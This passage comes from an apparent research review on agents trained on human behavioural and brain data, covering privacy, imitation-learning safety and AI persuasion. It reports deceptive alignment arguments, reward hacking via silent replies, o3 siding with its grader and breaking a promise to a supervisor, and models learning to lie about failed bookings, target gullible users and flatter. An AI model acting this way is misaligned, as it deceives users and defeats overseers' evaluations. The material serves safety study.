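The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities. At zero, their data has no effect, and larger values give weaker protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

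Suppose an employer wants to know how many of its staff have a certain illness. Each person's laptop sends the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer with probability 0.25. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone with the illness as from someone without it, so e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero. If the employer thought an employee had a 10% chance of having the illness, a "yes" would raise that to only 25%. With an ε of 5, a "yes" could raise it to 94%.

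The employer can still estimate the total, because it knows how often the laptops lie. The typical error in the estimated share of ill employees is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / n) / 0.5

This is about 0.9 percentage points for 10,000 employees. With 100 employees it is nearly 9 points, which makes the estimate almost useless for a rare illness.

To train a model with differential privacy, a developer limits how much each person's data can change the parameters, then adds noise to the total. If the guarantee covers only a single recording, it weakens as a person contributes more of them. For example, if ε, the limit on privacy loss, is 0.1 for each recording, someone who contributes 100 recordings could have a combined ε of 10, which is very weak protection.

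The loss of accuracy can be small when the data comes from enough people. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes more than 20 keyboard models that Google trained this way and released, and reports that they remained highly useful. A smaller group can be enough when the task is simple. In *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2019) added noise to the gaze data of 20 people. Software could then no longer identify them, but could still tell what type of document they were reading.

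Brain data are harder to protect with differential privacy, which requires a model to come out almost the same without any one person's data. Moussa and Toneva's speech model, for example, learned from scans of only three people, each of whom supplied a third of the data. Long recordings of a few people may suit training, but they make each person's contribution very difficult to hide.

### Removing one person from a trained model

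The surest way to remove someone's data from a model is to delete it and train the model again, but this takes too much computation to do for every request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster method. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model trained on the part that contained it. On a dataset of shopping records, this was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything.

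Each of those models learns from less data, which can make their combined answers less accurate. The approach also doesn't suit one very large model. Developers can instead adjust a finished model until it no longer reproduces a person's data, but it is hard to prove that none of it remains in the model.

Any kind of removal requires knowing which recordings belong to whom, and Meta said it could no longer tell. A developer that wants to honour deletion requests must keep a secure link between recordings and names, which is itself a privacy risk.

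### Consent to being simulated

Agreeing to be recorded is different from agreeing to be simulated. An employee might let her employer train a general agent on her expense claims but object to an agent that answers questions as she would. Such an agent could keep working after she left, and could offer opinions as hers on subjects she had never discussed, such as joining a union.

None of the neural data laws deals directly with models that imitate a person's decisions. Some American states restrict digital copies of a person's voice or appearance, but a model that imitates only decisions uses neither. The GDPR gives more protection, because predictions about an identifiable person are personal data, which that person can ask to see and sometimes object to. Vermont and Delaware will also give consumers access to inferences that businesses make about them, but their laws largely exclude employees.

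Consent to simulation should therefore be separate and specific. It should cover who can question the simulation, on what subjects and for how long, and what happens if the person changes their mind or dies. Park and colleagues adopted some limits of this kind for their simulations of 1,052 Americans. They planned to give researchers general access to combined answers, but to review requests for individual agents' answers.

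Withdrawing consent would be easiest if developers kept everything specific to a person outside the main model. If a simulation consists of an interview transcript given to an ordinary language model, deleting the transcript ends the simulation. Deleting a small adapter trained on one person's choices could work the same way. If the developer has mixed those choices into a larger model's training data, the person can withdraw consent but may never know whether the model still imitates them.

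## Does learning from human behaviour make agents safer?

Some researchers expect agents trained on recordings of human behaviour and brain activity to be safer than other agents. An agent that only copies people would act as people do, so others could anticipate its behaviour. These recordings might also teach an agent more about what people value than ratings can.

### Staying within what people do

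Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an advanced imitator would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor copy of a person, and training works to remove such differences.

They are much more worried about reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead, because developers train these to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Suppose an agent's reward is the number of expense claims that the accounts system accepts. If the agent can alter the system, it gets the most reward by making it accept every claim. A policy trained to imitate recordings of employees would give that plan a tiny probability, because nobody in the recordings did it.

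Most of the paper answers six objections. David Krueger suggested that "do this task in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "do this task as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue the task without human limits. Cohen and Hutter reply that people don't act optimally, and the training data reflect this. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to match what people actually do, so it favours a policy that predicts inefficient behaviour.

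Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a model can't imitate someone making a plan unless it can plan, and that it might use that ability to take control. Cohen and Hutter answered that working out a plan in order to predict a person's next action is different from carrying it out. The imitator also needs only the limited kind of planning that people do.

Deceptive alignment is harder to dismiss. In this scenario, part of the network has its own goals, copies people during training so that training won't change it, and pursues those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would come to believe in a world that continues after each training step, since that belief wouldn't help it predict people. They also argue that its only useful decision during training is to keep copying, so training should replace it with something simpler. They admit that this second reply is not conclusive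 and depends on the network's design. The first reply seems weaker for an agent built on a language model, because the model's training text includes a great deal about how companies train and release models.

The main argument assumes that the imitation is good. Nobody has recordings of what people do with unlimited power, so an imitation of a person might do almost anything if it somehow acquired such power. Cohen and Hutter argue that a faithful imitation wouldn't acquire it. But a developer can run thousands of copies at once, each working much faster than a person. Together they might achieve things that no person could, even if each action was one that a person might take. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 review by Mineault and colleagues, similarly warns that people may be unable to reason about simulated humans that run much faster than real ones.

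### Copying people's faults

An agent that poses no threat to humanity's survival can still file dishonest expense claims. If 5% of the claims in the recordings include a charge that the employee knew was not allowed, an accurate clone will include such a charge in about 5% of its own claims. A developer could delete the dishonest recordings, but would miss those in which the deceit succeeded, because they look just like honest work.

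In their review, Mineault and colleagues accept that people are an imperfect model for safe AI, given their wars, biases and failures to cooperate. They propose copying only selected features of the human mind, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand what others think. This assumes that researchers can separate the good features from the bad, which may not be possible. For instance, understanding what others think helps people deceive as well as cooperate. Mineault and colleagues also warn that some attempts to copy the brain could increase risk.

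The argument from predictability works better for honest mistakes. The review describes "alien errors", such as a vision program that labels a cow on sand as a camel because it relied on the background. A self-driving car could have a better safety record than human drivers and still be unacceptable if it occasionally swerved into a yard and hit a child for no reason a person could understand. Human-like mistakes are easier to prepare for. For example, companies ask a second person to approve payments because they know employees mistype amounts. However, a second copy of the same agent would be a poor check on the first, because both would tend to make the same mistake.

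An imitator resembles people least in situations that the recordings don't cover, and its errors there can compound. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks for help in such cases. It keeps several plausible models of the person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. Suppose one model of an employee gives a 70% chance of submitting the claim and a 30% chance of removing a charge, while another gives 40% and 60%. The imitator submits the claim 40% of the time, removes the charge 30% of the time and asks the employee the remaining 30% of the time.

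For one type of AI agent that learns to imitate a person, there is a proof that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the agent in charge. The agent also asks the person for help less and less often. The proof requires the models the agent considers to include an accurate model of the person, and the exact method takes far too much computation to run.

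### Adding reinforcement learning

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues, much as Silver and Sutton do, that imitation alone probably can't take an agent beyond human level. Developers who want to go further therefore add reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, as in Donoso's formulas for training on brain signals.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty gives much less protection than it seems to. An imitator with limited data can't rule out actions that the person would never take. Suppose an employee would never submit a blank claim, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1%. An agent that always submits blank claims receives a penalty of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, for the first one. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real employee.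 After a few blank claims, the imitator gives further ones a higher probability, so each adds very little to the penalty.

For an idealised imitator, an agent can provably use the first occurrence of a simple new event to switch to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward, at a small total penalty. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

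One experiment tested part of this argument on a language model called Mixtral. The model played a student in a conversation, and an agent that started from the same model played the teacher. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent learned to say nothing, the student said nothing back, and the agent kept collecting that half reward through a long series of empty replies.

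The total penalty in this experiment could not exceed 20, and the agent used much of it in the first few replies while establishing the pattern. GPT-3.5 preferred the agent's conversations to the original model's only 11% of the time, or 15% when the limit was 10. The original model would produce behaviour with a total penalty of 10 about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who had apologised for bothering them.

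One proposed solution is to penalise the agent for departing from an imitator that asks for help. If the imitator's candidate models include an accurate model of the person, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person. This would improve on current practice, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

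### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning may also change what an agent is trying to achieve. During training, a program called the grader scores the agent's answers. The agent can earn a high score by doing what its users and developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gave models false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on articles with the preferences swapped. Then they measured how often each copy used the first style:

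grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the test to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. If the articles had merely made one style more familiar, both copies would use it more and the gap would stay near zero. Some versions of the test replaced users with OpenAI's leadership. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages of training. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

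A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, reports how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
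|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was very honest when it believed that honesty earned reward. A developer who tested it under those conditions would have learned little about its behaviour under others.

These versions came from a run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between coding tests. But the method gave the expected result when other researchers trained a model to cheat on tests: the model's average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its grader, including a model first trained on human text.

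### Pleasing people and helping them

Mineault and colleagues, like Donoso, hope that brain data could convey human values better than ratings do. Their term for training on recordings of people making decisions is "brain-informed process supervision". In one version, a language model would generate predicted brain activity before each piece of text, much as reasoning models write out steps before answering.

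Another proposal is to infer the brain's reward system and build parts of it into AI, leaving out drives such as aggression and power-seeking. Many human rewards fade as people get more of them. Water, for example, stops being rewarding once a thirsty person has drunk a litre. An agent with rewards like these would have less reason to pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences.

But it is difficult to work out these rewards from recordings. The review cites a study in which a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting people's brain activity. If such different goals fit the recordings equally well, the recordings can't show which goal the brain has.

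Using a brain signal directly as reward avoids this problem but creates another. In an invented example, the employee asks whether she can claim the full £212 for her hotel, and a headset measures a reaction that is the sum of how useful an answer is and how pleasant it is to read.

| Answer | Usefulness | Pleasantness | Measured reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends." | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "Check the policy on hotel extras." | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
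| "No, take off the £14 minibar charge." | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Yes, and you've been very careful with this." | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The headset ranks the first three answers correctly, so a developer who tested it on ordinary answers would think it worked. But training pushes the agent toward whichever answer scores highest, which here is the flattering one, even though it is wrong.

Optimising a little for the measured reaction might still help. If usefulness and pleasantness varied independently and followed bell curves of the same width, about half of any gain in that reaction would come from usefulness. But a correct answer can't be made more correct, while there are many more ways to make it pleasant. Cohen and colleagues describe 2023 experiments in which researchers trained models on an imperfect copy of a known reward, and the true reward rose and then fell as training went on.

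Ratings have the same weakness. Involuntary signals are harder to fake, but that fixes only part of it. Someone paid per rating can click "good" without reading the answer, but can't easily produce the brain response of someone who has read it.

An agent can probably manipulate an immediate reaction more easily than a considered rating, however. A rater who notices flattery can mark the answer down, but a reaction in the first second comes before they have thought about it, and they can't take it back. The agent is also trained to raise the output of a decoder, which makes errors. If eye movements affect that output, as they may have in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with images, a layout that makes people look around less could earn reward without improving the answer.

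Højmark and colleagues used automated graders in their experiments, so applying their results to human signals is an inference. But a decoder that turns EEG into reward is also an automated grader, so an agent that had learned to look for what its grader rewards would have reason to study the decoder instead of the person wearing the headset.

Brain signals might therefore be more useful for checking answers than for rewarding them. If someone rates an answer highly while their EEG suggests doubt, the developer could ask another person to check the answer. This works only if the agent isn't rewarded for making the signs of doubt disappear.

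### Safety tests on matched models

The most direct evidence would come from comparing the honesty, caution or robustness of two models that differ only in whether they trained on human behavioural or brain data. In November 2024, Mineault and colleagues wrote that they had not yet seen a clear demonstration of brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four small language models on written moral judgements, with or without fMRI scans of people judging moral scenarios. Adding the scans didn't consistently improve accuracy. One model averaged 80.6% with them and 79.0% without, while another averaged 52.9% with them and 64.1% without. Some of these averages came from only three or four runs, and results varied widely between runs. The scans also didn't make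 the models' internal activity significantly more brain-like, so the experiment shows that this method failed but not whether a more brain-like model would make better moral judgements.

There is more evidence on robustness in vision. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. The 2024 review lists experiments in which adding data from the brains of mice or monkeys improved accuracy on altered images by 9% to 37%. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports small gains from human EEG as well.

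Most of the animal experiments compared brain-trained networks with ordinary ones rather than with networks trained on altered images, which is the standard defence. Mineault and colleagues compared imitation with this defence in a simulation, using a robust network in place of a brain. Under attack, accuracy was 45% with ordinary training, 62% with imitation of the robust network's internal activity, and 68% with training on altered images. Combining the last two methods added at most about one percentage point. In another simulation, the benefit of imitation shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the recorded activity, which is discouraging because real brain recordings are very noisy.

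Behavioural data can also improve robustness, and they are much easier to collect. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict which of three images people would choose as the odd one out. They used it to generate many more of these choices, then fine-tuned other vision models on them. The fine-tuned models made more human-like judgements and performed better on images unlike those in their training data. The 2024 review describes another experiment, in which people clicked on the important parts of pictures. Models trained to attend to the same parts were harder to fool.

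Even so, resembling the brain is different from being robust. The review cites earlier work in which robust networks matched brains better than ordinary ones did. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found instead that networks trained to resist altered images differed markedly from the visual areas of monkeys' brains. Researchers who want a robust model should therefore test its robustness directly.

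For language, the best-matched comparison is in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026). Merlin and Toneva trained models to predict brain activity badly while remaining equally good at predicting words. The comparison models were trained the same way, but with the brain scans in shuffled order, so these models kept their resemblance to the brain. Across more than 200 language tasks, the models that lost this resemblance did worse overall, although the results for GPT-2 were weaker and less consistent than for the other two models.

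This is evidence that brain-like features help with language, but none of the tasks measured safety. A model that understands language better could be more helpful or better at deceiving people. Merlin and Toneva's pairs of models would be a good starting point for a safety test, because researchers could ask both models in each pair the same questions about honesty and harm. The largest model has only about a billion parameters, so the test would need little compute, but its results might not hold for much larger agents.

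## Does a close model of a person make manipulation easier?

An agent that can predict how someone will react to a message can choose its messages accordingly. It might use this ability to explain things in terms the person understands, or to get them to do something they would otherwise refuse.

### Predicting the response to each message

The agent first writes several possible messages. A model of the person then predicts the response to each one, and the agent sends the message with the best prediction:

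choose m to maximise P(yes | m, person)

Suppose a hotel-booking agent earns commission on room upgrades and is dealing with two travellers, Ruth and Sam. The table gives the chance that each would buy the upgrade.

| Message | Ruth | Sam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It includes breakfast, which costs £18 on its own." | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| "Only one room is left at this price." | 10% | 40% | 25% |
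| "Most guests choose the upgrade." | 15% | 20% | 17.5% |

If the agent has no information about either traveller, it does best by sending both travellers the second message, which works 25% of the time on average. With an accurate model of each, it tells Ruth about breakfast and Sam about the last room, and the average success rate rises to 35%.

The ten-point gain exists only because Ruth and Sam respond best to different messages. If the breakfast message worked best on Sam too, the agent would send it to both, and even a perfect model of each person would add nothing.

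An agent with a poor model of people can persuade fewer of them than an agent with no model. If the agent mixes up the two travellers, its average sales rate is only 12.5%. If it identifies each traveller correctly with probability q, the average is 0.35q + 0.125(1 − q), which is better than sending everyone the single best message only when q is above about 0.56. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, but correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one.

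Tailoring a message is not necessarily manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition in which rational persuasion appeals to reason and sound arguments, while manipulation misrepresents facts and appeals to biases. Ruth can check the price of breakfast and decide whether she wants it. If ten rooms are left, the message to Sam is a lie. Even if the message is true, it may work mainly by rushing him. The agent's formula doesn't distinguish between these cases because it counts only whether the person says yes. A developer could instead reward the agent when travellers are still happy with the upgrade a week later, though that is harder to measure.

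### What personal details have added so far

Early experiments suggested that tailoring messages to the recipient worked well. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more influential than unmatched messages.

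The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people had short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received sociodemographic details about the participant, such as their age. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Participants who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human without the details.

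That comparison changes two things at once, since the opponent is an AI and also has personal details. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates their effect. The original article reported a significant difference (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error and revised this to P = 0.07 in *Author Correction*. The details raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. If the chance of greater agreement were 50% without the details, that interval would put it between 49% and 69% with them.

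*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study and gives a more precise answer. In it, 76,977 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 models about a political issue, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. The researchers tested three ways of personalising the conversation. One put the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it in the model's instructions. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts, either to fine-tune the model or to help it choose replies.

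| Change | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Personal details | 0.43 points |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 points |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 points |

The last row is the method from the hotel example. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Predicting responses therefore makes a chatbot more persuasive, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing who it is talking to. The gain was smaller, about 0.6 points, for models that large companies had already trained extensively.

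The two studies' main findings conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues' main result compares an AI with people, while Hackenburg and colleagues compare the same AI with and without personal details. After the correction, Salvi and colleagues' data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues found a small average effect in a study large enough to detect one.

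The hotel example suggests why the effect is small. On political questions, a reply full of apparent facts seems to persuade most people best, so giving each person a different kind of message adds little. A chatbot that starts with no information about someone can also learn about them from what they say during the conversation.

### Persuasion without knowing the person

A smaller experiment from 2026 found no clear benefit from giving an AI personal details about the user. Wachowiak and colleagues gave an AI adviser a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker of two candidates. In some conversations, the adviser also received the user's personality scores and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. Across four scenarios, the difference in its success rate with this profile ranged from −19 to +20 percentage points, and none of the differences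 was statistically significant. The experiment had only 120 participants, too few to detect a moderate effect in any one comparison.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, showed how persuasive a chatbot can be by providing information. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

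Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell which chatbots were making things up. An agent can therefore mislead someone without a model of them. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points after five to ten months.

Close models could still make manipulation easier, for two reasons. These experiments gave the AI only a questionnaire's worth of facts about each person, whereas an agent with access to someone's screen could learn from years of messages and decisions. A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. If personal details moved 2% of people by an extra 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. The average alone can't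 show whether this happened.

### Learning to mislead the most susceptible users

An agent can learn to target such a minority without anyone intending it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, in rounds of conversation with another model, which played the user and gave a thumbs up or down.

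The model behaved well at first in nearly all test situations, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a flight booking failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error message. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded agreement.

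The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible. Each conversation came with background about the user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or overdependent and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from this background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who checked a random sample of 100 conversations would expect to find about two harmful ones.

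The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but sometimes taught the model being trained to manipulate more subtly.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers had written signs of gullibility into their backgrounds. Gullibility is harder to detect in real users, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a commercial model would learn to target them. But it does show that the training method rewards targeting whenever the model can detect those signs.

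Later events suggest that the basic problem is real. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which flattering AI advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 increasingly sided with its grader is more general evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue approval.

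### What live signals add

In a text conversation, an agent sees only what the person chooses to write. Cursor movements, gaze or heart rate could show a reaction to every message, including the ones the person doesn't answer. An agent could use these signals to learn faster which messages work and to choose when to send them. Two recent systems use such signals to help people.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for people answering difficult knowledge questions in a survey. Earlier research had found that often fewer than 10% of people use optional help. The assistant measured skin conductance and mouse movement, learned each person's normal pattern, and offered an explanation when it predicted that they were struggling. In a test with 32 people, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%. The system missed 22.9% of the moments when someone needed help,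 down from 50.9%.

The comparison conditions offered help at random or deliberately bad times, so the improvement came from good timing and not just from having help available. However, it came from using mouse movement and skin conductance together, and skin conductance is much harder to record.

In *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether brain signals add information beyond what behaviour provides. Players wearing a headset and an EEG cap had to shoot enemy spaceships while sparing friendly ones. There were too many ships for a player to deal with, so an agent called OLIVE drew lines pointing to likely enemies outside the player's view. OLIVE had to infer which ships were enemies from the ships the player shot and from the player's EEG in the moments after their eyes settled on a ship.

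OLIVE treats the shots and the EEG as two sources of evidence and estimates how reliable each one is. A single EEG reading is weak evidence, as with the decoders that detect a robot's mistakes, but the EEG also covers the many ships that a player looks at and never has time to shoot. OLIVE combines the readings with the ships' appearance to infer which type is the enemy.

When the game changed the enemy's appearance without warning, the version with EEG adjusted 14.7 seconds sooner than the version that used only the player's shots, or 1.27 times as fast. This is some of the best evidence for Donoso's argument, because the EEG added useful information beyond the player's actions. But the case is narrow, because the decoder had trained on each player beforehand and only had to detect whether they recognised a target, which is very different from detecting doubts about an argument.

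A seller could use the same signals. An agent that detects when someone is struggling could wait until they are tired before offering an expensive upgrade, and one that detects recognition could identify which product drew their attention. Li and colleagues warn that hidden use of brain data risks manipulation.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden sensing during arguments with a chatbot. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

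Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, they moved towards the chatbot's position 53% of the time with sensing and 26% without. Once they knew, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. There was no clear sign that knowing changed how far their opinions moved. One participant said that even after being told, they couldn't work out what the chatbot was doing with the signals.

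These effects are far larger than those of personal details in the big political study, but the experiment can't show that the signals caused them. Turning sensing on gave the chatbot both the signals and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The instructions alone might have changed its style, and it did ask fewer questions when sensing was on. A better comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate. If it were just as persuasive, the person's own signals would have added nothing.

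### A model on the user's side

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) thinks a close model of a person could be their best defence against manipulation. His great-aunt stopped answering her own phone because of scams, and her daughter now screens her calls. Gwern expects that most people will soon need similar help against AI-written scams and propaganda. He proposes that each person should have a model that emulates their personality, values and preferences.

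A guardian angel, as he calls it, would train continually on its user's emails, chats and past decisions. It would screen the user's messages, direct other agents on their behalf and ask the user when it was unsure. After each answer it would update its parameters so that it didn't have to ask the same thing again.

Gwern argues that an assistant that closely models one person would be harder to trick than an ordinary assistant. An ordinary assistant serves everyone, so it has to treat almost any request as possibly legitimate, but a model of one person could recognise that this person would never email their passwords to a stranger.

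He doubts that such a model needs constant recording. Daily life is repetitive, so he thinks well-chosen questions would reveal more about someone's values than constant recording would. He thinks brain data will probably be useful in the long run but is too expensive for now. Measuring personality from brain scans as accurately as a questionnaire does might require scanning hundreds of thousands of people or more.

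In online discussions of *Guardian Angels*, one reader objected that copying someone's values doesn't guarantee an ally, since a model that has copied a person's self-interest might pursue its own interests instead of theirs. Another expected attackers to find new tricks, such as messages disguised as information about the user's preferences. A third asked whether the guardian should help someone addicted to sports betting find better odds or stop betting. Gwern wants the model to help people develop their ideals, but whoever decides which of a person's desires count as ideals has a lot of influence over that person.

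### Who controls the guardian

A guardian protects its user only if it acts in their interest. Gwern rejects running it on home computers, which he considers too unreliable for most people, or on ordinary cloud services, which he considers too easy for hackers and police to search. He prefers tamper-proof servers that the user reaches through an encrypted connection and can check for altered software. He also thinks a start-up should build the system, and that its founders should keep most of the votes so that investors can't change its purpose. The user would then have to trust the founders' intentions and every update they issue.

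Companies already sell less ambitious versions. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on their preferences, and that a new company, First Person Labs, wants to personalise models further. MK describes in *Your AI agent will run your errands* people who let agents such as Google's Gemini Spark and the open-source OpenClaw read their email and shop for them. Many of these agents keep a text file, often called "soul.md", that describes who the agent is and what it values. Users can read and correct a text file much more easily than preferences stored in a model's parameters.

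The owner of such an agent may have interests other than the user's. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose from five books. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% picked a sponsored book, compared with 22% when search results displayed sponsored books prominently. An agent that already knows someone's tastes and handles their purchases would be well placed to do the same.

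People may also come to trust an agent just by using it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had information from a questionnaire, and others had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Most persuasion experiments involve a single conversation, so they miss these gradual changes.

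### What a copy would allow

The worst case for a guardian is that someone steals a copy. The thief would have a private version of the model in the hotel example, and could test messages on it without alerting anyone. If each message has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of N messages works is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each message independently has a one in a thousand chance of working, a scammer who sends ten real emails has a 1% chance of success. A scammer who tests 5,000 messages on a copy of the target has a 99% chance of finding one that works on the copy.

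Today's simulations predict individuals poorly, so a message that works on a simulation might not work on the person. But a stolen guardian is an exact copy of the filter that screens the person's messages. Whatever gets past the copy will probably get past the original too, at least until the original's next update. Regular updates would help, as Gwern suggests, but the thief would still have the person's emails and secrets.

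A thief could also use the copy to impersonate its owner. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) warns that people can already fine-tune models on someone's private writing and run them on an ordinary laptop. A copied guardian would be better at impersonation because it would model both how its owner writes and how they make decisions.

An AI can give users some protection against manipulation without a close model of them. Wachowiak and colleagues tested a "warden", a second AI that reads the user's conversation with an AI adviser and privately warns the user about possible manipulation. The warden reduced the success rate of an adviser with a hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though it was a weaker model than the adviser and knew nothing about the user beyond the conversation.

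The warden also made people too suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In an investment task, it reinforced some people's fear of losses, although their stated goal was to earn as much as possible. A guardian that knew its user well might avoid some of these false alarms. The researchers could test this by giving the warden a short profile of the user, which would do much less damage if it leaked than a copy of the user's mind would.
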